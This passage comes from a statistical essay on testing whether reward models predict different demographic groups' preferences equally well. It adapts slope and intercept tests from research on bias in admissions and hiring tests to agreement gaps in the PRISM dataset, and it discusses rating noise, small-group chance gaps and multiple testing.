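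The order of the tests matters when the groups' lines cross. Suppose gardeners' ratings rise steeply with reward, anglers' rise slowly, and the lines cross at the average reward. An analyst who tested the intercepts first, assuming equal slopes, would find no gap and might stop there. The joint test in step 1 can detect that the lines differ.

A non-significant slope test is weak evidence that slopes are equal. Aguinis and colleagues took a large study of a job aptitude test that had found no slope differences and calculated its statistical power, the probability of detecting a real difference. The power was 10% in a comparison of 17,020 white and 1,212 Black workers, and 5% in another comparison with 6,296 Black workers. These figures make the study look weaker than it was, because they assume that the true differences were as small as the observed ones. In the larger comparison, the correlations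 between score and performance were 0.15 and 0.14, so there was very little difference to detect. But unequal group sizes, unreliable ratings and a narrow range of scores all reduce power, so a large total sample does not guarantee high power.

Aguinis and Culpepper suggest choosing among the three regressions by how well they predict new data instead. They either test the regressions on a fresh sample or choose the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly a regression fits and adds a penalty of 2 for every parameter. This avoids the all-or-nothing significance threshold but still requires a lot of data. In one of their simulated cases, the reference group's slope was 0.5 and the focal group's was 0.069 lower. With 1,000 people, the regression with equal slopes predicted new data best on average. It took 5,000 people for the correct regression to predict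 best.

### From test scores to ratings of responses

PRISM participants rated responses from 1 to 100, so a researcher can regress those ratings ($Y$) on the rewards ($X$). Two features of such data would distort the result.

The overall level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary for each prompt. Suppose a one-point higher reward goes with ten more rating points for everyone, but retired people happen to ask questions whose responses all score 1.5 points too high. At the same reward, their ratings will be 15 points lower than other people's, even though both groups like their responses equally. Random variation in level from prompt to prompt also flattens the slope, especially in a group whose questions are more varied.

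The researcher can remove both problems by subtracting each prompt's average reward and each user's average rating for that prompt. This also removes a user's habit of rating everything high or low. But it sets every group's intercept to zero, so only slopes can be compared. To compare intercepts, the researcher needs people from all groups to rate the same responses, or a reward model fitted directly to numerical ratings.

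The other problem is that the ratings aren't independent. PRISM has about 49 ratings per person, and the usual $F$ test would treat them as coming from 49 different people. One unusual member of a small group could then make the whole group look different. Clustering the standard errors by person fixes this, as does a regression that lets intercepts and slopes vary by person.

### From ratings to choices between two responses

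A choice has only two possible outcomes, so a straight line no longer fits. Logistic regression replaces it with the S-shaped curve $\sigma$ from the Bradley–Terry model. If $d = r_A - r_B$ is the reward gap between responses A and B, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(a + b\,d + c\,G + s\,dG).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the intercept and slope in the reference group, and $c$ and $s$ are the differences in intercept and slope between the groups. The tests are the same as before, except that the analyst compares likelihoods instead of shares of variance.

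Bradley–Terry training assumes that $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1 for everyone, so each group's slope can be compared with 1. If a group's slope is 0.5 and its intercept is 0, the reward model is overconfident about that group. When one response scores two points higher than the other, the model predicts that 88% of people will choose it, but only 73% of the group do.

If an LLM judge gives a probability $p$ that A is better, the researcher can use $\ln(p/(1-p))$ as the gap. If the judge gives only a verdict, the gap is +1 or −1. Without an intercept, the slope is then the agreement rate on another scale, so the regression adds no information.

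The labels "A" and "B" are usually arbitrary, and when they are, both groups' intercepts must be zero. Swapping the responses turns $d$ into $-d$, so for the reference group the equation gives the probability of choosing the response formerly called B as $\sigma(a - b\,d)$. That probability must also equal one minus the original probability of choosing A, which is $\sigma(-a - b\,d)$. The two expressions are equal only if $a = 0$. The same argument gives $a + c = 0$ for the other group, so $c$ is also zero, and any intercept difference that appears in the data is noise.

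The order of responses in a dataset can also distort the intercept, because many preference datasets list the chosen response first. If an analyst labels that response A, A wins every comparison and the estimated intercept grows towards infinity.

An intercept is meaningful when the researcher orders the responses in each pair by some property, such as length. If A is always the longer response, $a$ measures how much the reference group favours longer responses when the rewards are equal, and $c$ measures how much more the other group favours them. If $a$ is 0 and $c$ is 0.4, the reference group picks the longer of two equally rewarded responses 50% of the time and the other group picks it 60% of the time. When the longer response's reward is one point higher and both slopes are 1, these rates rise to 73% and 80%. The reward doesn't capture the other group's preference for length, so a single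 curve for both groups underpredicts how often that group chooses the longer response.

This intercept captures only the taste for length that the reward model misses. If the reward model already favours long responses, users may love them and still have an intercept of zero. If $a$ is large and $c$ is zero, the reward model has the same large error on length for both groups. Longer responses also tend to contain more facts and caveats, so an apparent taste for length may be a taste for either of those. PRISM is poorly suited to testing for a length effect because its responses are all short.

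A researcher can order the responses in each pair by other properties, for example by putting the warmer response first, or the one that declines to take sides. With several properties, it is easier to keep the existing order and add the difference in each property, such as word count, to the regression, both alone and multiplied by $G$. These differences change sign when the responses swap places, as the reward gap does, so the order doesn't matter.

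### Differential validity without differential prediction

The slope is not the only thing that determines an agreement rate. If people's choices follow the logistic curve with no intercept, the agreement rate on pairs with a reward gap of size $|d|$ is $\sigma(b\,|d|)$. It rises with the slope, but also with the size of the gap. Here are three invented comparisons of two groups:

| Slopes | Typical reward gaps | Agreement rates |
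|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 73% and 62% |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 2 and 1 | 88% and 73% |
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 1 and 2 | 73% and 73% |

In the top row, the groups see equally close pairs, but reward predicts choices less well in one group. This is differential prediction, and it causes a gap in agreement. In the middle row, the agreement rates are even further apart, but the curve is the same for both groups, so any two users facing the same reward gap are equally likely to choose the response with the higher reward. The agreement rates differ because one group got closer pairs. This is differential validity without differential prediction. In the bottom row, the agreement rates are equal even though the slopes differ.

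This matters for the regional agreement gaps of up to eight points that Li and colleagues found in PRISM, because the groups judged different pairs. Pairs from later turns are usually closer, so a group with longer conversations would probably have closer pairs on average. But if the slopes were equal, the typical reward gap would have to be almost twice as large in one region as in another to produce agreement rates of 68% and 60%. That seems like a large difference for prompts alone to cause, but nobody can rule it out from the agreement rates.

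Researchers in medical and other machine learning face the same problem when they compare a model's accuracy across groups. *Understanding Challenges to the Interpretation of Disaggregated Evaluations of Algorithmic Fairness* (Pfohl et al., 2025) recommends adding tests of conditional independence. For reward models, such a test would check whether choices still depend on the group among pairs with the same reward gap, which is roughly what the slope and intercept tests do. The paper also warns that if the way people or cases were selected makes the data unrepresentative, both accuracy comparisons and conditional independence tests can mislead unless the researcher makes explicit assumptions about the selection. PRISM involves this kind of selection by design, because the participant's top-rated answer determined which model wrote all the later pairs.

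A slope test needs much more data when the slopes are close. If every pair has a reward gap of 1, it takes about 290 independent pairs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between slopes of 1.0 and 0.5. For slopes of 1.0 and 0.9, it takes about 7,800. Pairs from the same person aren't independent, so the real requirement is higher. The number of people matters too. PRISM has only three Sikhs, so we couldn't learn much about Sikhs in general from it, however many pairs those three rated.

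### What a lower slope could mean

Even a well-measured difference in slopes has more than one explanation. Suppose a user chooses A whenever $w\,d + u$ is above zero, where $w$ is how much the user cares about what the reward measures and $u$ is everything else that affects the choice. If $u$ follows a logistic distribution with spread $k$, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{w}{k}\,d\right).$$

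The slope is therefore $w/k$, and the choices alone can't separate $w$ from $k$. A group with a slope of 0.5 may care half as much about what the reward measures ($w = 0.5$, $k = 1$). Or it may care just as much but choose twice as noisily ($w = 1$, $k = 2$), perhaps because its members are reading in a second language or rushing through a paid task. Both cases produce the same choice probabilities, so collecting more judgments would not distinguish them.

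"Noise" here also includes consistent preferences that the reward model doesn't capture. If someone always picks the friendlier response but the model ignores friendliness, their choices will look erratic when compared with the reward scores. Researchers can distinguish such preferences from careless choices by showing people the same pair twice. If a group with a low slope repeats its choices as reliably as other groups do, the reward model is missing something its members care about, and carelessness doesn't explain the low slope.

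In linear regression on ratings, by contrast, random error in the ratings scatters the points around the line but doesn't change its expected slope. However, a group that uses only the middle of the slider will have a flatter line, even if its opinions are as strong as other groups'.

### Do unequal lines prove that the test is at fault?

In 2010, the psychologists Meade and Tonidandel argued that Cleary's method "fails to tell us what we really want to know", namely whether something is wrong with the test itself. Their journal article appeared with several replies, and a blog post for people who work in hiring, *June '10 IOP Part II* (2010), summarises the exchange. The groups' regression lines can also differ because the criterion is biased, the test scores contain random error, or the regression leaves out something else that affects the outcome. For example, a supervisor who underrates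 one group of workers will make a sound test appear to overpredict that group's performance.

Aguinis and Culpepper derive how random error in scores can create an intercept difference between groups. Suppose ratings depend on a response's true quality $T$ in the same way for two groups, $50 + 10T$, but only 80% of the variance in scores $X$ reflects true quality. The error flattens the slope from 10 to 8 in both groups, but each group's line still passes through its own average score and rating. If one group's average score is 2, its average rating is 70 and its line is $54 + 8X$. If the other's average score is 1, its average rating is 60 and its line is $52 + 8X$. The intercepts now differ by two points, and a common line would tend to overpredict ratings for the lower-scoring group, even though the groups differ only in their averages.

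Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, go further and argue that equal regression lines are a poor definition of an unbiased test. One of their reasons is that the apparent direction of bias can depend on whether performance is predicted from scores or scores from performance. Suppose test scores and job performance each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.5 within both groups, and the minority averages 1 point lower on the test and 0.7 lower on performance. The majority's regression line for predicting performance from scores overestimates minority workers' performance by 0.2, so the test seems to favour them. But minority workers average 0.65 points lower on the test than majority workers who do the job equally well, so the test also seems to be biased against them.

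Borsboom and colleagues also rely on Millsap's proof that, with rare exceptions, a test can't have both equal regression lines and measurement invariance when the groups differ on the trait it measures. A test designer could even equalise the lines by adding questions that are unfairly hard for the lower-scoring group. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that psychologists should prefer measurement invariance.

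I find this convincing for a test meant to measure ability, but less so for a reward model, which is meant to predict what people prefer.

In *Orthogonal Regression, the Cleary Criterion, and Lord's Paradox*, Kane and Mroch (2020) distinguish between two purposes, predicting an outcome from a score and estimating the underlying relationship between them. Ordinary regression, which assigns all the error to the outcome, is best for prediction, but it tends to distort the underlying relationship when both the score and the outcome contain error. They consider orthogonal regression more plausible for estimating that relationship because it allows for error in both, though it needs strong assumptions about where the error comes from. Ordinary regression is therefore the right tool for a developer who wants to know whether rewards predict anglers' choices.

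Reward models also have an advantage over tests, because researchers can have two groups of users judge the same responses but can't make two groups of students get the same test scores. When both groups judge the same responses, the average reward and the errors in the rewards are identical for both, so the intercept difference in the example with $T$ disappears.

A biased criterion, one of Meade and Tonidandel's other explanations, would mean that the fault lies in the ratings rather than the reward model. This could happen if a slider's design leads one group to give lower ratings than its members intend. Omitted variables are a weaker defense of a reward model. Nobody expects an admissions test to measure how much tutoring a student will get, but a reward model is supposed to represent people's overall preferences. If it leaves out friendliness, and one group cares about friendliness,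 that is a failure of the reward model.

Meade and Tonidandel wanted to keep regression, but they advised analysts to check first whether individual test questions work differently across groups, to compare the groups' averages on both the test and the criterion, and not to discard a test just because the regression lines differ. They also wanted the profession to stop using the term "test bias" because it covers too many different things.

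Some commentators questioned whether ordinary practitioners could carry out such analyses, and Meade and Tonidandel partly conceded the point. Others objected to using one fixed procedure in such different situations, or complained that the debate still neglected why a test might be biased and what group membership means for people who belong to several demographic groups. The objection most relevant to reward models was that the proposed checks work mainly for tests with many questions and are harder to apply to a single overall rating. A reward model normally gives one number per response, so a researcher would have to treat individual prompts or pairs as the questions. In their response, *Final Thoughts on Measurement Bias and Differential Prediction* (2010), Meade and Tonidandel clarified the scope of their recommendations but still held that the field should revisit Cleary's model after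 relying on it for 30 years.

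## What did decades of slope and intercept tests find?

Cleary tested whether the SAT was biased against Black students. At the one college where the regression lines differed, a common line overpredicted Black students' grades, the opposite of what critics of the test had feared. Larger studies have mostly found the same overprediction, with little difference in slopes between groups. They also find that a common line underpredicts women's grades. Since 2010, researchers have argued over how much of this pattern is real and how much comes from the statistical method.

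### Admissions tests

In *Test Bias: Validity of the SAT for Blacks and Whites in Thirteen Integrated Institutions*, Temp (1971) looked in particular for colleges where an equation suited to white students would predict lower grades than Black students earned. At many of the 13 colleges, no single equation fitted both groups. But the equation for white students generally predicted grades for Black students that were about the same as those they earned, or higher. No conclusion held for every college, and Temp urged admissions officers to study their own students.

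The largest study, *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions* (Mattern and Patterson, 2013), came four decades later and used data on more than 475,000 students who entered college between 2006 and 2008. Mattern and Patterson worked for the College Board, which owns the SAT. When they predicted first-year grades from SAT scores and high-school grades, adding the student's group explained another 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points of the variance, depending on the groups and the corrections applied. Letting the slopes differ as well added 0.1 to 1.3 points. Mattern and Patterson called this minimal. As in earlier studies, their plots showed that the predictions were too high for Black and Hispanic students and too low for women.

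Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2016), in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, reanalysed the same data and expressed the gaps in grade points on a 0-to-4 scale. Among students with the same SAT scores and high-school grades, women earned 0.15 points more than men on average. Black students earned 0.19 points less than white students, and Hispanic students 0.10 less.

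A small rise in explained variance can reflect a sizeable error for a small group. Black students made up about 9% of the Black–white comparison. A gap of 0.19 points for 9% of students adds roughly 0.09 × 0.91 × 0.19², or 0.003, to the variance. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, that is only 0.6% of the total variance. The gap for women is smaller but adds about twice as much because women are half the students.

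The size of the gap also depends on which other predictors are in the equation. The table shows how many percentage points of explained variance group membership adds to each set of predictors, before any corrections. The figures come from squaring the average correlations that Aguinis and colleagues recomputed from the data.

| Predictors | Women and men | Black and white | Hispanic and white |
|---|---|---|---|
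| SAT only | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| High-school grades only | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

High-school grades mispredict Black students' college grades by more than the SAT does, so a college that dropped the SAT because of this problem would probably have made larger errors. For women, the SAT's errors are larger than those of high-school grades.

Some of the gap by race may be a gap between schools. Mbekeani and Koretz, in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, point out that the usual studies don't separate the two. If Black and Hispanic students more often attend high schools whose graduates of every race do worse in college than predicted, the shortfall will show up as a racial difference in a regression that leaves out the school.

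### Employment tests

Research on hiring tests, which usually measured performance by supervisors' ratings, reached much the same conclusion. According to Aguinis and colleagues, the consensus in 2010 was that slopes rarely differ between groups and that, where intercepts differ, the common line overpredicts the performance of minority workers. A well-known review of 85 years of research had concluded that the tests were not biased against minorities or women. Researchers had reported similar results in the Netherlands, Israel and South Africa.

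However, the individual studies were often small. The median sample was 68 people in 406 studies of hiring tests published between 1954 and 1969, and 113 people in 86 studies published between 1983 and 1994. Samples of this size can show whether a test predicts performance at all, but they're nearly useless for comparing slopes between groups. The many studies that found no slope differences are therefore weaker evidence of equal slopes than they seem.

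### Why an unreliable test overpredicts the lower-scoring group

As the earlier example with a response's true quality showed, random error in scores can create an intercept difference between groups that differ only in their averages. A short derivation gives the size of that difference. Suppose the outcome depends on a trait $T$ in the same way in both groups, and the test score is the trait plus random error:

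$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + e, \qquad X = T + E.$$

The test's reliability, $\rho$, is the share of the variance in scores within a group that comes from $T$.

An admissions officer sees $X$, not $T$. For a member of group $g$, whose mean is $\mu_g$, the best linear estimate of the trait is

$$\hat T = \rho X + (1-\rho)\mu_g.$$

This pulls each score part of the way back toward the group's own mean, because a score far above the mean probably includes some good luck. Putting the estimate into the equation for $Y$ gives each group's regression line:

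$$\hat Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\rho X + \beta_1(1-\rho)\mu_g.$$

The slope, $\beta_1\rho$, is the same in both groups, but the intercepts differ by $\beta_1(1-\rho)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$. If $\beta_1 = 1$, the reliability $\rho$ is 0.8 and the group means are one point apart, the intercepts differ by 0.2.

Take two applicants who both score 0.5, one from a group with a mean of 0 and the other from a group with a mean of 1. With $\beta_0 = 0$, their expected outcomes are 0.4 and 0.6. If the groups are the same size, the common line predicts 0.5 for both, which is too high for the applicant from the lower-scoring group and too low for the other. Collecting more data doesn't remove this difference, which disappears only if the test is perfectly reliable or the groups have equal means.

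But unreliability probably explains only a small part of the overprediction in the SAT data. If scores and grades correlate at $r$ within each group and the group means are $d$ standard deviations apart, the formula gives an intercept difference of $r\,d\,(1-\rho)/\rho$ standard deviations of the outcome. The SAT sections had a reliability $\rho$ of about 0.9, so with $r = 0.5$ and $d = 1$ the difference is 0.06 standard deviations, or about 0.04 grade points if grades have a standard deviation of 0.7. The observed gap between Black and white students was 0.19 grade points.

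Measurement error can't explain the result for women either. Women averaged slightly lower than men on the SAT in those years, so measurement error alone would have made the test overpredict their grades. Something the SAT doesn't measure, such as study habits or course choice, must raise women's grades relative to men's. High-school grades probably reflect some of the same things, which would explain why adding them halves the variance that gender contributes.

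### The 2010 challenge

Aguinis and colleagues argued that the standard tests would tend to produce the usual findings even if those findings were wrong. They simulated more than three million combinations of sample size, group sizes, reliability, range of scores and true differences between groups, with 5,000 samples for each. When the slopes truly differed, the test detected the difference 56% of the time on average, even though the difference accounted for an average of 6.8% of the variance in outcomes.

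In one set of cases, slope and intercept differences each accounted for 1% of the variance. The samples had 300 or 400 people, 20–30% of them from the minority group, and included only people whose test scores were in the top 30–40%. The tests detected the intercept difference 88% of the time and the slope difference 9% of the time. The intercept difference was estimated at 2.6% of the variance and the slope difference at 0.1%. A researcher would conclude that the groups differ only in intercepts, even though the two differences were equally large.

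Range restriction, where the data cover only a narrow range of scores, is one reason these tests can miss differences in slope. A college knows the grades only of students it admitted, who mostly have high scores. Suppose two groups' lines meet at a low score and spread apart as scores rise. Among admitted students, the analyst sees only the part where the lines are far apart, and over that short range they look almost parallel.

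The simulation paper also calculates how often an unreliable test produces a significant intercept difference when none exists in the true scores. With a reliability of 0.8, a mean gap of one standard deviation and a minority share of 20%, a significance test at the 5% level finds a difference in 11.7% of samples of 250 people and 45.8% of samples of 1,500. The rate rises with sample size because larger samples make the effect of measurement error easier to detect.

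These are false alarms about the underlying relationship between ability and performance, but not about prediction. Employers select people by their observed scores, which include measurement error, and a common line fitted to those scores does overpredict the lower-scoring group's performance. So the argument casts more doubt on the cause of overprediction than on whether it occurs.

The point about slopes is harder to answer. Even the large study of a job aptitude test had only 10% power. To reach 80%, it would have needed about 32,000 Black workers instead of 1,212, about 90,000 white workers instead of 17,020, and much more reliable ratings. Aguinis and colleagues add that undetected differences can matter. They estimate that using one regression line for both groups would have wrongly denied jobs to about 250 of the 1,212 Black workers. The estimate can be this high because the test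 predicts performance weakly, with correlations of 0.15 and 0.10. The regression lines are therefore nearly flat, so a tiny vertical shift greatly changes the score needed for a given level of predicted performance.

### The replies

Mattern and Patterson replied to the simulation with a study that used a much larger sample than earlier ones and corrected for range restriction and for error in both scores and grades. The corrected results partly supported the simulation's challenge. In the Black–white comparison with all corrections, differing slopes added 1.3 percentage points of explained variance, while the intercept difference added about 0.5. Some of the 1.3 is chance, since adding four more terms to a regression always raises the variance explained. But 1.3 is far below the average of 6.8 assumed in the simulation, so artefacts are unlikely to be hiding large slope differences.

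For employment, Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, avoided the disputed intercept test altogether. Their method works from the group means and the correlation between score and performance. In a simplified version with equal slopes, if the minority's average score is $d_x$ standard deviations lower, the majority's line predicts that its performance will be $r\,d_x$ lower. If the actual performance gap is $d_y$, then

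$$\text{overprediction} = d_y - r\,d_x.$$

With $d_x = 1$ and $r = 0.3$, the line predicts a performance gap of 0.3. If the actual gap is 0.4, the line overpredicts minority performance by 0.1, and if the actual gap is 0.2, it underpredicts it by 0.1. Berry and Zhao used averages from earlier research, corrected for artefacts, and found that cognitive tests still typically overpredicted African American workers' performance, in both simple and complex jobs and whether or not the slopes differed.

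In the formula, correcting $r$ upward for range restriction raises the predicted gap and can turn overprediction into underprediction. This is roughly what happened with Hispanic workers. In 2020, Berry and colleagues combined separate averages for the three quantities and found that tests underpredicted Hispanic workers' performance by 0.21 standard deviations. Sackett, Zhang and Berry (2021), in *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection*, then found 119 studies that reported all three quantities for the same workers. In those studies, tests overpredicted Hispanic workers' performance by 0.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, depending on the corrections. Sackett and colleagues attribute the reversal to different corrections for range restriction, and to the earlier work's mismatched samples and its use of a correlation for all workers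 combined instead of the majority group's.

Matching the samples was an improvement, but other researchers questioned the assumption that the 119 studies needed little correction for range restriction. It is still uncertain whether tests overpredict or underpredict Hispanic workers' performance. The evidence that tests overpredict Black workers' performance is much stronger, although it depends on supervisors' ratings being fair.

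### Differences between colleges

Aguinis and colleagues argued in a 2016 reanalysis that averages hide how much colleges differ. They treated each year's entering class at each of 176 colleges as a separate sample. Intercepts differed significantly between women and men in 81% of samples, between Black and white students in 62%, and between Hispanic and white students in 41%.

Slope differences were less common. For SAT sections, between 4% and 19% of samples had a significant difference, depending on the section and the groups. About 5% would by chance, so the 4% for women and men on the writing section is no more than chance would produce. For high-school grades, slopes differed significantly between Black and white students in 40% of samples. On average, one extra point in high-school grades went with college grades 0.46 points higher for white students and 0.32 points higher for Black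 students. The usual claim that slopes don't differ therefore holds fairly well for the SAT and race, but not for high-school grades.

Results at individual colleges could be far from the average. At one college in 2006, Black and white students had nearly identical regression lines for the SAT reading section. At another in 2007, among students with average SAT maths scores, Black students' grades were about half a point lower than white students' grades. Sampling error and the other artefacts explained most of the variation between samples, but left unexplained about 29% of the variance in the Black–white intercept gap and 34% of the variance in the slope gap for high-school grades.

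In the estimates by Aguinis and colleagues, intercept gaps between groups varied in size across colleges but seldom in direction. The Black–white gap averaged −0.19, with a true standard deviation across samples of about 0.09. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, Black students with average scores were overpredicted in about 98% of samples, and Hispanic students with average scores in about 92%. Women were underpredicted almost everywhere. These intercept estimates don't support the paper's conclusion that differential prediction looks minimal only because overprediction at some colleges cancels underprediction at others. That explanation fits the slopes for SAT scores better, since they differed in both directions and averaged out to almost no difference by race.

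In their 2024 paper, Aguinis and Culpepper returned to these data and compared three regressions by the Akaike information criterion. The one that allowed both intercepts and slopes to differ fitted best in all 247 Black–white samples and all 264 Hispanic–white samples. Such a uniform result is hard to reconcile with the 2016 analysis, in which fewer than half the Hispanic–white samples had a significant difference in intercepts. The 2024 paper combined the four predictors into one score, which may explain some of the change. But some samples may have had as few as 15 Black or Hispanic students, and in samples that small, a simpler regression should have fitted best at least sometimes by chance. The best fit also doesn't show whether the differences are large.

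The more useful part of the paper is its account of why slopes differ. In each group, the observed slope is

$$b_g = \beta_g\,\rho_g + \nu_g,$$

where $\beta_g$ is the slope for true scores, $\rho_g$ the reliability in that group and $\nu_g$ the contribution of omitted variables that are related to the trait. Two groups with the same true slope of 1 will have observed slopes of 0.9 and 0.8 if the test's reliability is 0.9 in one and 0.8 in the other. Aguinis and Culpepper suggest that mentoring programmes and differences in course difficulty could affect these terms, and that both vary between colleges. The College Board data contain no information about such things, so this remains a list of possible causes.

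### What carries over to reward models

Tests of whether a reward model predicts one group's preferences worse than another's have low power for the same reason slope tests do. The precision of a comparison between two groups depends on the harmonic mean of their sizes, which is always less than twice the smaller one. Comparing 300 people with 43, the size of the smallest regional group in PRISM, is about as informative as comparing two groups of 75. Increasing the larger group to 3,000 makes it only as informative as comparing two groups of 85. Developers who want to know whether a reward model works for a small group have to recruit more people from that group.

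Range restriction can also occur with reward models. If a company uses a reward model to choose which responses users see, its logs contain mostly high-reward responses, much as a college's records contain mostly students with high scores. In such logs, a slope difference can look like an intercept difference. Showing some users random responses would restore the full range.

The colleges in these studies are analogous to products, reward models and kinds of prompts. A reward model could track one group's preferences too weakly on politics and too strongly on cooking, and still have the same average slope for that group as for everyone else. Researchers should estimate the average gap and how much it varies between kinds of prompts after allowing for sampling error.

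The direction of error transfers less well to reward models. Admissions tests overpredicted Black students' grades even though these students scored low on average, so a group's low scores don't show that a test underpredicts that group. Whether a reward model underpredicts a group's preferences likewise needs checking against people's choices or ratings. But the admissions finding gives no reason to expect that a reward model overpredicts how much Black users will like a response. That finding depends on average scores, courses and high schools, which have no obvious equivalents for reward models.

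The derivation from unreliability does apply when groups see different responses, provided that rewards are comparable across prompts. Suppose a chatbot's answers are worse in Bengali than in English, and the reward model measures quality with some error. A single regression line for both groups will then overpredict Bengali speakers' ratings. Overprediction can help an applicant win a place in admissions, but here it would harm Bengali speakers, because the developer would think the answers are better than users find them and have less reason to improve them.

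## Can a lower agreement rate arise without any fault in the reward model?

Yes, because an agreement rate also depends on how consistently people answer, how many people each group contains and which responses they saw. If two groups differ in any of these, a reward model that predicts both groups' preferences equally well can still have different agreement rates for them. Researchers can check for each of these artefacts, and can do some of the checks with the published PRISM results.

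### Inconsistent answers

People who judge the same pair twice don't always make the same choice. Suppose each person has a settled preference on every pair but reports the opposite with probability $e$, the flip rate. If the reward model matches the settled preference with probability $f$, the true fidelity, it matches the reported choice with probability

$$a = f(1-e) + (1-f)e.$$

The first term covers pairs where the model is right and the person doesn't flip. The second covers pairs where the model is wrong but a flip makes it look right. If true fidelity is 75% in two groups, but one group flips 10% of the time and the other 20%, the agreement rates are 70% and 65%, a gap that comes entirely from the difference in flip rates.

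Because of flips, even a predictor that got every settled preference right would match only a share $1-e$ of the reported choices. This share, called the noise ceiling, is 90% for one group here and 80% for the other.

To measure the flip rate, researchers can show people some pairs twice. Two independent answers agree if the person flipped neither time or both times, so the retest agreement is

$$r = (1-e)^2 + e^2,$$

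or 82% and 68% in the two groups. Working backwards gives the flip rate and then the true fidelity:

$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2r-1}}{2}, \qquad f = \frac{a-e}{1-2e}.$$

Both groups come out at 75%, as they should.

Real retest agreement can be as low as in the noisier group. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot responses that drew on their personal details with responses that didn't. Ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. By the formula, 68% agreement means a flip rate of 20%. But with so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 57% to 79%. A change to "about the same" also counted as a disagreement, although it isn't a full flip.

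The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy can be higher than the retest rate, because a retest compares two noisy answers, while accuracy compares a prediction with only one. The reward model in that paper reached 72.8% accuracy on the strong preferences, close to the retest rate of 73.9%, but it may still have room to improve. If people are equally likely to flip on every pair, the ceiling is about 85%. If some pairs are coin tosses and people never flip on the others, the ceiling equals the retest rate, 74%. The true ceiling is probably in between.

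Average preferences can be measured reliably even when individual choices are hard to predict. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, reports that preferences estimated from two random halves of its data matched almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975. The paper notes that these figures do not define a human ceiling. If 60% of a large population prefers A, two large random halves will each show about 60%, but someone who knows only that figure can't predict individual choices correctly more than 60% of the time.

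Measuring how well human annotators agree with each other can sometimes rule out noise in their ratings as the cause of a lower agreement rate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the average correlation between two human annotators' ratings was 0.967, so their inconsistency would not explain any substantial disagreement with an LLM judge.

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with 15–20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. Repeating 5% of items adds about 5% to the cost. A researcher needs about 150 independent repeats per group to distinguish retest rates of 82% and 68% with 80% power. PRISM has no planned repeats, so flip rates are hard to estimate for its groups.

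### Gaps that come from small groups

Chance makes some groups look better predicted than others, and picking out the best and the worst exaggerates the effect. Suppose a reward model agrees with every group 65% of the time, and an auditor has 100 independent pairs from each of five groups. Each observed rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35/100}$, or 4.8 points. The expected distance between the highest and lowest of five such rates is 2.33 standard errors, so the auditor should expect a gap of about 11 points where none exists. The expected gap shrinks with more pairs and grows with more groups:

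| Number of equally well-predicted groups | 100 pairs each | 1,000 pairs each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 11.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 14.7 points | 4.6 points |

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found this upward bias in all the common summaries of group differences they examined. As a result, an attribute with many categories tends to show a larger gap than one with few, even when the real differences are equally large.

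Their remedy is to use the variance between groups instead of the largest gap, and to subtract the part that sampling error explains:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}(Y_k-\bar Y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat\sigma_k^2.$$

Here $Y_k$ is the agreement rate in group $k$, $\bar Y$ is the average of these rates, $\hat\sigma_k$ is the standard error of $Y_k$, and $K$ is the number of groups. In the example with five groups, the two terms are equal on average, so the estimate is centred on the correct value, zero.

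The usual way to compute a confidence interval is bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the data and recalculating the result. It fails here because resampling adds more noise to what is already in the data. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero, even after the correction above. A second correction, for the resampling noise, raised the share of intervals containing zero to over 99%. The choice of method also changed the conclusion on census data, where a classifier that predicted people's incomes seemed to detect high earners better in some racial and age groups than in others, but the corrected intervals included zero.

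The same reasoning applies to the religion gaps of 8 to 16 points that Li and colleagues found in PRISM. The three Sikhs in the dataset rated responses on only 52 turns of conversation, which yield roughly 140 pairs. A rough calculation from the listed group sizes suggests that if a reward model predicted all ten religious groups equally well, chance alone would still produce an average gap of about seven points between the best- and worst-predicted groups. For the nine regions, all much larger, the average would be only about two points. Eight of the nine reward models had regional gaps well above that, at more than five points, while the gap for RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B was about what chance would produce.

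### Many tests on the same people

Li and colleagues made 81 comparisons, one for each pairing of nine reward models with nine attributes. If there were no real differences, about four would be significant at the 5% level by chance. They found 58, so chance can't explain them all, but it may explain some. The simplest safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.06%.

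By this standard, 37 of the 81 results remain significant. Location and religion are still significant for eight models each. Ethnicity falls from nine models to six, age from eight to five, and employment status from eight to one. No result for education remains significant. Bonferroni is a strict correction, and some of the results it removes are probably real. But all nine models were tested on the choices of the same 1,396 people. A fluke in one group's choices can affect every model's results, so nine significant results are much weaker evidence than nine separate studies would be.

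A chi-squared test on pooled pairs also treats each participant's roughly 45 pairs as independent. Like the ratings they come from, they aren't, and pairs from the same opening turn even share responses. Statisticians summarise the loss of information with the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

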